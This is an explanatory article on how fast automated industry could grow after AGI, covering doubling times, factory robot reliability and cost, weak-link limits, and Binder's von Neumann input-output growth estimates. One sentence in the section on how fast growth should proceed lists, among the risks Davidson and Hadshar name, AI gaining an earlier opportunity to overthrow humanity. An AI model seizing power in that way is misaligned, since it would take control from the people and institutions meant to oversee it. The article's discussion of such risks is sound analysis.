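# Industrial expansion after AGI: whether governments would restrain automated factories or let them grow rapidly

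## What industrial expansion after AGI means

Industrial expansion after AGI is the growth of physical production that could follow if machines could do all the work of making things, including making more machines. Factories now need people to build and run them, so the size of a country's workforce limits its output. AI-controlled machines might remove that limit. Researchers estimate that industrial output could then double every year or two, compared with every few decades now. Governments could slow or speed up this growth through their powers to grant or refuse building permits, tax profits, buy weapons and sign treaties. The question is whether they would let automated production grow as fast as it could.

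*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses roughly this definition in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and adds a practical test, which is whether one could hand the system a task, as one would to a skilled contractor, and expect competent work. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Binder's case for fast growth requires neither superintelligence nor new production technology. *Capital* means the lasting equipment and structures used in production, such as machine tools, power stations, buildings, robots and computers. An *automated industrial base* is the set of mines, power plants, factories, robots and computers that together could produce more of themselves without human labour.

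### Why output depends on the number of workers

If a firm with a hundred lathes and a hundred machinists buys a hundred more lathes without hiring more machinists, the new lathes mostly stand idle and output barely rises. Whole economies face the same problem. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital. Little goes to building extra factories, mainly because there would be nobody to staff them, rather than because people are unwilling to save. Machines can be made in months, but a new worker takes most of two decades to raise and train.

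Robots that could do a machinist's job would let a factory add lathes without hiring more machinists. The robots could run lathes that cut parts for more robots, so a firm that reinvested its output would have more output to reinvest, and its growth would compound. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find it a robust result that full automation of production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically.

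Binder argues that an economy able to manufacture its workers can grow by building more of them, even if its technology stops improving. This seems to conflict with the standard economic teaching that countries already well supplied with machinery grow mainly through new ideas, but Binder says that teaching applies to economies that cannot manufacture their workers. Machines would have to take over construction, machining, assembly and the rest of heavy industry, but the industrial part of the economy could grow just as fast whether or not they could also replace lawyers or babysitters.

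### Where the idea came from

The central theory came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to compute the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs and reinvests everything it produces. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. The data came from Wassily Leontief, who in the 1930s developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, might list the electricity, ore and machining that smelters need. In 1945 Leontief used the tables to project how much steel the United States would require in 1950 and, as Binder recounts, came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners, worried about a war with the Soviet Union, adopted the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise, decades before anyone connected the speed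 of industrial growth with AI.

The economist Robin Hanson modelled how growth changes once machines substitute for human labour. Announcing *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he wrote that steady growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more. In the later model in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), computers raise wages while they do only the few jobs that suit them best, then lower wages as they take over the other jobs.

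On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, estimated that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. The industry makes more than 60 million vehicles annually, and he assumed it would produce a similar mass of robots. The estimate is based on mass alone, and Shulman granted that a good robot costs more per kilogram than a car. He also asked how long a set of computers, robots and factories would take to produce another set equal to itself, a question later work has tried to answer. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) gave such expansion its usual name in *The Industrial Explosion*. They call the text a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

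### The industrial explosion and the intelligence explosion

An *industrial explosion* is a rapid growth of physical production that begins once machines build the machines that do the work. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid growth of AI capability that begins once AI does AI research. Trammell and Korinek similarly distinguish automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from automating research, which lets them improve themselves. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the research centre GovAI, cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems already completed 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

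Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later, because cognitive tasks, especially in AI research, are easier to automate than physical ones. Cognitive tasks are less varied, and they produce documents, notes and screen recordings that an AI can learn from, whereas data about physical work is expensive to gather. They are also done entirely on computers, so they aren't affected by dust, breakages or late deliveries.

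They also expect it to run more slowly, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so the AI work a dollar buys doubles in about eight months. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the equivalent doubling for robots takes one to four years. At one year, robots would improve almost as fast as AI, so this reason carries only moderate weight. The stronger reason is that robots and factories take longer to produce. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, while the first millions of even a perfect robot would take years to manufacture, and a complex factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train. Present growth rates are consistent with this. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate in Forethought's *Preparing for the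 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that, if trends continue, the research effort of AI systems will still be growing about 25-fold a year when it matches that of human researchers. By comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025.

The two processes would still reinforce each other. Better AI would design better factories, and more factories would supply the chips and electricity that AI runs on.

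### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, which would overlap in practice.

In the first, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI could follow the job, advise on each step and coordinate work between crews. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the forum version of *The industrial explosion* estimates that it would take a few years. They multiply three factors to get the tenfold figure. Good direction might make the average manual worker as productive as the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean in studies within firms, for a factor of about 2. Good management might make the average firm as productive as the top firms, for a factor of about 3. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could take up manual work,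 for another factor of 2. The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

This estimate could be too low or too high. In remarks that a commenter quoted under *The industrial explosion*, David Manheim objected that it assumes worker quality is normally distributed, when the real distribution may have a long upper tail. If the best workers are many times better than the average, copying them brings a larger gain. For a different calculation, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which workers three standard deviations above the middle produced 25 times as much. The estimate could be too high because every factor multiplied to reach it concerns labour and its organisation. A crew that lays bricks ten times as fast needs ten times the bricks, and advising bricklayers does not increase the kiln's capacity. Shulman reached a similar five- to tenfold gain by raising workers everywhere to rich-country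 productivity, but called this a naive view that ignores the time needed to build new tools. The first two factors may also partly count the same gain twice, if the best firms owe some of their lead to better staff. The lack of equipment seems the most serious of these problems, since output in the early years would have to come largely from existing plants.

In the second stage, factories become fully autonomous. Once AI direction has raised human workers' output as far as it can, further demand pays for robots that replace those workers, first in some tasks and eventually in all. Davidson and Hadshar picture machines spread over many factories, each producing parts for others, so that the whole array can reproduce itself although no single robot would. Many early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment is designed for human bodies; later designs would drop that constraint.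 At this stage the size of the human workforce no longer limits growth, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doubling times on the order of a year.

In the third stage, machines at a very small scale, eventually the atomic scale, assemble larger structures. Smaller things can be built faster because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so can take in material faster. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer from such cases that machines might one day double in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, renames this stage "atomically precise manufacturing". It is by far the most speculative of the three stages. Animals prove that fast reproduction is possible, but they don't build industrial goods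 such as power stations. Shulman thinks the chemistry may well work but prefers not to base the argument on it. Governments would face the political problem even without this stage, because yearly doubling would already cause enough upheaval.

### Doubling time

Percentages give a poor feel for growth this fast, and writers on the subject mostly use *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g, so a quantity growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in roughly seven years. Over t years, a quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T).

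| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate | Size after 10 years, starting from 1 | A case for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% a year | 1.26 | Physical output today, which doubles every few decades |
| 6 years | 11.6% a year | 3.2 | The latest doubling of the world's robots, in Davidson and Hadshar's account |
| 2 years | 34.7% a year | 32 | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars in times of high demand |
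| 1 year | 69.3% a year | 1,024 | Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy |

After ten years, an economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large as one that started at the same size and doubled every two years. Disputes over whether an automated economy would double in one year or two therefore matter more than they sound.

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. At the latest growth rate of 9 per cent, the number would double again in eight years. China's stock doubled faster, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024 (China Daily, 2025). All of this growth depended on human workers, so it shows the pace before robots build robots.

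A short doubling time means little when the starting quantity is tiny. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months, but from a base of about 16,000 units in 2025, and they regard the trend as probably anomalous. Doubling times can also measure different things. Denain and Rivière track robots made per year, Davidson and Hadshar the number of robots in existence, and Binder the physical output of the whole economy. Especially in the early years, the number of robots could grow quickly while total output hardly grew.

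### How fast it could, would and should grow

Much of the disagreement about the industrial explosion comes from people answering different questions. How fast production *could* grow is a question of engineering and accounting that depends on what machines need, what they produce, and how long they take to build. Input-output tables help answer only that question.

How fast it *would* grow depends on what people do with the machines. Owners may sell the output for consumption instead of reinvesting it, voters may object to the factories, and governments may forbid them. Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that none of their stages is inevitable, since humans may choose to stop. Binder allows for that choice but doubts that it could last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, the profits would be enormous, and if one country refused, "someone would say yes." That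 may be right, but it is a political forecast, and Binder's growth calculation, which covers 402 industries, provides no evidence for it. Evidence would have to come from how states have behaved when a profitable or powerful technology frightened them.

How fast production *should* grow is a question of value, separate from how fast it could grow and what governments would allow. Someone could accept Binder's arithmetic in full, expect governments to block the factories anyway, and think them wrong to do so. Davidson and Hadshar list the relief of hunger and disease among the gains from growth. The dangers they list include a single country dominating the rest and AI having an earlier opportunity to overthrow humanity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human deliberation would not speed up along with technology in general, though they do not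 claim that fast progress is worse than slow. They cite Robert F. Kennedy's judgement that if the decision in the Cuban missile crisis had been forced within twenty-four hours, it would have been quite different and far riskier.

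## Whether machines could do all the work of production

Binder estimates that output could double every year in an economy where machines do every job in industry. Factories in 2026 are a long way from that. But if AI could do all the cognitive work people do, it could also run machines skilfully and cheaply enough to replace manual workers.

### From office work to physical work

Binder argues that AGI would have the skills to operate machinery and lack only the machinery, because it could by definition do every job that people do remotely. Some of these jobs require such skills. A mechanical engineer has to picture objects in three dimensions and predict how they will behave, an animator has to make bodies move convincingly, and some remote jobs demand control in real time. Progress in AI already helps robotics. Language models direct robot arms and fly drones, and systems trained on recordings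 of people steering robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can steer robots. Under this definition, slow progress in robotics is a reason to expect AGI later. An AI that had mastered nearly all office work might still handle cloth badly, because office work such as animation doesn't require feeling fabric slip.

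Binder argues that robots have lacked good control rather than good hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. The alternative was for a person to operate the machine remotely. People have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery. Remote control saved no labour, because every machine still needed an operator, so it made sense only where a person could not be present. AI operators would remove the need for human ones, which would make these machines useful in other places too.

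The machines would not need to look human either. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. An engineer designing a factory for robots could also bolt a drill to a robot's arm instead of building a hand to hold it. Much of the workforce would be self-driving excavators, cranes and fixed robot arms.

Recent reporting partly supports the claim about hardware. In Reuters's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), half a dozen industry executives and researchers describe excellent machines that lack the intelligence for general work. But Reuters also visited a training centre in Liuzhou where people wearing headsets steer humanoids through simple jobs such as packing noodles. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. Lack of intelligence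 cannot explain those failures, because people are controlling the robots. The cause may be the headsets and controllers, or the robots' hands. Matt Culver, a mechanical engineer quoted in EMSNow's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*, calls hardware the limiting factor.

Endurance is another problem. According to eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*, the wheeled robot Volvo is training in Ghent can lift 15 kilograms briefly but only 8 continuously. Binder's examples of skilled remote work come from specialised machines, while his prices come from cheap general-purpose ones. Neither shows that a $30,000 robot could do a machinist's job all year, even with a machinist operating it.

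### What robots could do in factories by late 2026

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, but it takes long runs of ordinary work to learn how often the robot fails and how much help it needs. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, a task-by-task review from early 2026, found a wide gap between demonstrations and routine use. Of the five industrial tasks it covers, only picking and placing varied goods in warehouses had reached full commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan arm does this at close to human speed, and roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

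Assembly was much further behind. The closest thing to a robot building IKEA furniture was one that positioned planks while a person drove all the screws. Physical Intelligence showed robots opening locks with keys, but its success rate across that set of challenges averaged about 52 per cent. The main weakness was *transfer*, the ability to cope with objects, places and tasks outside the training data. At least one company has since made large gains. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed the whole task in 56 per cent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour.

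Several humanoids have done factory work for months. Figure's earlier model spent 11 months in BMW's body shop in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placing metal parts in welding fixtures, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) reports that it ran for 1,250 hours over about ten months, or roughly four hours a day. Vedomosti adds that most humanoids in factories are still test projects, and that specialised robots weld cars more cheaply and reliably than humanoids would.

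A maker of wheel bearings in China has used about a dozen Kuavo humanoid robots for a year to load and move parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98 per cent over about 1,000 hours. The robots take 35 to 40 seconds for a job that a skilled worker does in 15, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

Xiaomi's car factory shows how quickly such figures can improve. In March 2026 its humanoid loaded nuts correctly 90.2 per cent of the time in a three-hour run, and by July the company reported 98 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that in an eight-hour shift of about 379 cycles, the robot would fail nearly eight times and a person fewer than four. The robot's failure rate had still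 fallen almost fivefold in four months. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not disclose the robot's uptime or how many parts it handled, so the 98 per cent may not reflect performance over weeks of work.

The best published figures come from a tablet factory in Nanchang. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) says eight Agibot robots ran there around the clock from 23 to 28 June. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports 140 continuous hours on that line with a 99.9 per cent success rate. That would still mean a failure about every three hours at the 310 units an hour IIoT World gives for the installation. Some robots are also faster than people at a single job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that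 taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker took 18.

Manufacturers reported nearly all these numbers, for tasks they chose. Each number also covers only one workstation, and errors add up along a production line. If a product passes through 50 stations and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of products get through without a failure, compared with 95 per cent if each station succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Lou Lingtong, whose company Aitu makes sewing robots, told Xinhua that humanoids could perform individual processes well but could not run a whole production flow without people.

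Mining is further along. Caterpillar and Komatsu have thousands of self-driving haul trucks at work in remote mines, according to Epoch AI. Building sites are harder to automate because they change every day, and the robots there mostly do single tasks such as bricklaying or surveying.

These robots all run on AI that falls short of AGI, so their failures do not refute Binder's conditional claim. But they suggest that much of the effort goes into the last few percentage points of reliability, which greatly affect a robot's value.

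### What a robot would cost per worker replaced

Binder reasons that a humanoid uses much the same parts as a car, such as motors, batteries and sensors, and should therefore cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make it in similar numbers. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours of work, or about six weeks if it ran nonstop.

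The calculation assumes a job that people would otherwise do day and night, which takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks. In a factory that runs one 40-hour shift a week, the same robot needs 25 weeks rather than six. The BMW robot passed 1,000 hours, but over many months.

Today's robots are also more expensive, slower and less reliable than the one in the example. Epoch AI lists Figure's humanoid at $130,000. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech admits its Walker S2 achieves only 30 to 50 per cent of a person's productivity. The company's target for 2027 is 80 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with figures like these. It assumes a task that takes a person 15 seconds, so each completed cycle is worth 12.5 cents. It also assumes that the robot works 20 hours a day at 40 per cent of human speed and that a worker needs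 two minutes to clear each failure.

| Robot | Net saving per hour | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's example: $30,000, human speed, 24 hours a day, no failures | $30.00 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000, slower, no failures | $12.00 | 18 weeks |
| $130,000, slower, no failures | $12.00 | 77 weeks |
| $130,000, slower, fails 2% of the time | $9.84 | 94 weeks |
| $130,000, slower, fails 10% of the time | $1.20 | 15 years |

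A robot that costs four times as much and works at less than half the speed still pays for itself in about a year and a half, which many firms would accept. Aitu estimates that its own sewing robots pay for themselves in 18 months. But a robot that fails a tenth of the time is almost worthless, because people spend nearly as much time clearing up after it as it saves them. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Elon Musk, whose company Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in 2026, has called reliability a central obstacle.

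The table leaves out repairs, installation, electricity and computing. Binder does not price the computing either, since nobody has yet built the AI required. He points instead to tasks AI can already do, such as transcription and routine translation, typically at far lower cost than people. The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly, so an AGI that cost as much as a worker when it appeared would cost a fraction as much within a year. If computing cost $3 per robot-hour, Binder's six weeks would become just under seven, while the robot in the last row would lose money every hour it ran. Machine labour would therefore be cheap even if the estimates of price and speed were badly wrong, provided the robots rarely needed help.

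### If one task in twenty still needs people

Even if robots became reliable at almost everything, the few tasks that nobody could automate could still limit output, however cheap the other tasks became. A task that limits output in this way is called a *weak link*.

In a hypothetical factory, 100 people make 100 pumps a day. Each pump requires 20 tasks, and five people work on each task. Machines then take over every task but one, say final inspection, and can do them in any quantity. If the five inspectors carry on as before, the factory still makes 100 pumps a day. If the other 95 people join them, it can make 2,000. To make more, the factory needs more people or a machine that can inspect.

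Real production is less rigid. The factory could make extra pumps and scrap the doubtful ones, which would save inspectors' time. Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0, every pump needs a fixed amount of each task, as in the example. As σ rises, doing more of one task makes up more easily for a shortage of another, and once σ reaches 1, no single task can cap output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. In their equations, when machines do 95 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)) if the work people do on the remaining tasks stays the same, and by 20^(1/(1−σ)) if people start out spread evenly over all the tasks and then move to the remaining ones.

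| σ | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no rise | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder answers the objection by arguing that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. That matches the top right-hand figure in the table, so he is not relying on any flexibility between tasks. He also expects that engineers would probably have automated the final tasks by then, though in an economy that doubles every year they would have only 4.3 years to do so.

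The reply works best when most people could learn the remaining task within weeks. Many of the jobs that robots could not do in 2026 can be learned that quickly, including threading flexible cables and putting furniture together, so it seems a good answer for ordinary assembly work. It works badly when the task takes years to learn. If only one in ten of the displaced pump workers could become an inspector, there would be 14 or 15 inspectors instead of 100, and output would rise less than threefold. Workers must also live near the work or be willing to move. The factor of 20 also depends on the remaining tasks employing a twentieth of the workforce. If they employ a quarter, the limit is fourfold, which output that doubles every year would reach in two years.

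Where the weak links are in the economy also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Factories could expand even if people kept doing the first three. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which machines replace labour only in making capital goods, and the capital stock still grows rapidly while consumer services continue to need workers. Rewiring matters more, because new factories also need electricians.

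### Two low forecasts and what they assume

Jones and Tonetti first measure how much automation contributed to past growth in the United States. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and to judge how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Productivity grew mainly because work passed from people, who improve slowly at a given task, to machines, which improve quickly. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later productivity growth would not have happened.

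They then project this process forward, in a model where automation also speeds up research and so leads to further automation. They run it at two speeds:

- In the slower run, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. Economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.
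- In the faster run, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is what the equations yield when growth keeps accelerating; in reality some physical limit would intervene first.

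These projections are sensitive to their assumptions. If automation had been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and projected an income gain of 19 per cent by 2060. They warn in both drafts that the numbers may change.

Binder's reply about freed workers does not answer the slow projection, because firms in the model already move workers to wherever they are most useful. Growth in the model is slow because automation is slow. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode once machines could do everything, so they and Binder disagree mainly about how long the last tasks would take to automate. In the past, each machine did a particular job, and engineers had to design the next one. AGI could do the design work itself, which is a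 good reason to expect automation to move faster than it has in the past. How much faster is unknown, and robots would still have to become reliable at each task. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, largely because it assumes earlier automation.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reaches a much lower forecast with a simpler method. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces his inputs: about 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI, and only 23 per cent of those count towards the gain, which leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. If AI cut the cost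 of that work by 15 per cent, total productivity would rise by 0.7 per cent. Acemoglu himself forecasts a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his inputs, estimated 0.7 points a year.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the 4.6 per cent is an assumption about what AI can do. Binder objects that it essentially holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level for ten years. With AGI, the share would include most industrial work, and the changes would be too large for the theorem to describe well. The method also doesn't account for robots that build more robots. Acemoglu's forecast may be a fair guide to an economy where AI stays a modest office tool, but it is little help in predicting one where machines can do the physical work.

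### Tasks the law reserves for people

A task may require a person because machines can't do it, or because the law demands a person even though a machine could do it. For example, rewiring an old house is hard for a robot, but even if robots did it perfectly, a rule that a licensed electrician must approve the finished wiring would still apply.

If people have to do the inspection in the pump factory, output is limited equally whether the reason is poor robots or a safety law. Better robots remove a technical limit, usually step by step and eventually everywhere, but only lawmakers can remove a legal one. They could do so in a day, or one country could keep its limit after others had dropped theirs. Licensing can also weaken Binder's reply, since displaced workers cannot move into a reserved task until the state lets them.

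Some tasks reserved for people might also require more workers as the number of machines grows. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people will remain in demand as overseers who decide which values AI should follow. If a law required one human supervisor for every ten robots, a country with 10 million supervisors could run at most 100 million robots, however capable the robots became.

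## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Once machines did all the work in industry, growth would depend on how quickly the existing mines, power plants and factories could produce a duplicate set. Von Neumann's method calculates that speed from what each industry uses up and how much equipment it needs.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. A machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year, using 2 units of energy. A machine in a power plant produces 8 units of energy a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

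If the economy has 100 machines and puts 80 in machine shops and 20 in power plants, the plants produce 160 units of energy, exactly what the shops need to make 80 machines. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones, so the economy gains 70 and grows at 70 per cent a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the shop, the economy doubles in 0.69 / 0.70 years, or just under twelve months.

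No other division of the machines yields a larger net gain. With 50 in each industry, most of the energy goes to waste and the net gain is 40. With 95 in the shops, the remaining five produce enough energy for only 20 new machines, and the net gain is 10. The economy can keep growing at 70 per cent, its Von Neumann growth rate, by dividing its new machines in the same four-to-one proportion.

A shorter calculation gives the same growth rate. To make one machine a year, the economy needs one machine in a shop and a quarter of a machine in a power plant, or 1.25 in all. Each machine therefore adds 1/1.25 = 0.80 machines a year, and wear removes 0.10, leaving a growth rate of 0.70. If every machine ran twice as many hours, half as many could produce the same output, and the rate would rise to 1/0.625 − 0.10 = 1.50. Even if the longer hours also doubled the wear, the rate would be 1.40.

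### The general problem

In a real economy, steel requires electricity, power plants require turbines, and turbines require steel. With n goods, one equation keeps track of all of them:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

- x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each good.
- A is a table whose entry A_ij is the amount of good i used up in making one unit of good j, such as the electricity in a tonne of aluminium.
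- B is a table whose entry B_ij is the stock of good i that an industry must hold to make one unit of good j a year, such as the lathes in a pump factory.
- D is a table whose entry D_ij is the part of that stock that wears out each year.
- c is what households consume.

The left side is what the economy produces, and the right side is where it goes: into other products, repairs, new capacity and consumption. To find the fastest growth, set c to zero and look for a steady path on which every output rises at the same rate g. Outputs are then x(t) = v·e^(gt), where v is a fixed mix of goods, and the equation becomes

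(I − A − D)v = gBv,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. Mathematicians call this a generalised eigenvalue problem. It asks for a mix v at which one growth rate works for every industry.

Rearranging gives Mv = (1/g)v, with M = (I − A − D)^(−1)B. The entry M_ij is the amount of good i that the whole supply chain must produce to build and maintain the capital that makes one unit of good j a year. In an economy that produces more than it uses up, M has no negative entries, so the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that its largest eigenvalue has a corresponding output mix v with no negative outputs. The fastest steady growth rate is 1 divided by that eigenvalue. In the two-industry economy, the eigenvalue is 1/0.70, about 1.43, and the mix is two units of energy for every machine.

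### What the American data give

Binder solves this problem with official US figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his essay. He takes A for 398 industries from the 2017 input-output tables, and B and D from records of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He adds public roads, water systems and power stations, which brings the capital stock to about $34 trillion. He then adds an industry that makes robots and one that sells computing. In the model, each $30,000 robot replaces about four workers, and a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130.

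The result depends on how many hours the equipment runs. American factories often run one shift a day. Binder therefore also uses emergency utilisation, the output that manufacturers tell the Census Bureau they could sustain in a national emergency, with time off for maintenance. For his theoretical maximum, he assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The table starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time.

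| Costs included | Growth rate a year, emergency utilisation | Doubling time | Growth rate a year, 168 hours a week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free and all output is reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels at twice the capital cost | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
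| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two sets of columns. Robots could change tools faster than people do, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. If plants kept their current hours, the rate with construction lags would be 0.45, and output would double in about 18 months.

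These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's does not. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 4.7 per cent to nearly 20. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the changeover would take several years.

In his essay, Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows a larger effect: at emergency utilisation, a tenfold rise cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. The main conclusion still holds, because an economy that doubles every 18 months is growing about twenty times as fast as today's. But the cost estimates could be off by more than a factor of ten, because Binder takes the computing needed to replace a person from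 a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

Results for other rich countries are similar. For 18 members of the OECD, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation at present working hours with coarser tables of 45 industries. He sets aside Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and Britain, where the capital figures look faulty. The other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States comes out at 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables, because coarse categories average fast industries with slow ones. The similarity across countries is good evidence that the American result does not come from a quirk of American bookkeeping. China, the largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder found no reliable data. He expects China would be somewhat faster, since its industry uses more labour and less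 machinery.

### Waiting for factories to open

Steel at a building site produces nothing until the factory opens. This delay matters little in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. But if the economy doubles every year, materials tied up in an unfinished factory for two years could otherwise have become four times as much capital.

A model with a single good shows how the construction lag slows growth. Let K be the stock of capital and g0 the rate at which it would grow without any lag. If materials take L years to become working capital, the capital that enters service today comes from the smaller stock of L years ago:

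dK/dt = g0·K(t − L)

If K grows steadily at rate g, the earlier stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). Substituting this gives g = g0·exp(−gL), or

g·exp(gL) = g0

The formula has g on both sides because the faster the economy grows, the more a given lag slows its growth. The table gives the solutions for two lag-free rates.

| Lag-free rate | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag |
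|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 a year | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 2.00 a year | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

If an economy's growth rate without any lag were two and a half times as high, its actual growth rate with a two-year lag would be only about 60 per cent higher. The faster an economy could grow without the lag, the more it gains from building quickly.

The approximation is close to Binder's full model, which gives structures and equipment separate lags and yields 0.66 when both lags are three months and 0.58 when both are six. His main estimate assumes six months for structures and one month for equipment. Since builders commit materials gradually, the average beam or pump sits unused for about half the construction time, so a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. Binder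 thinks robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months.

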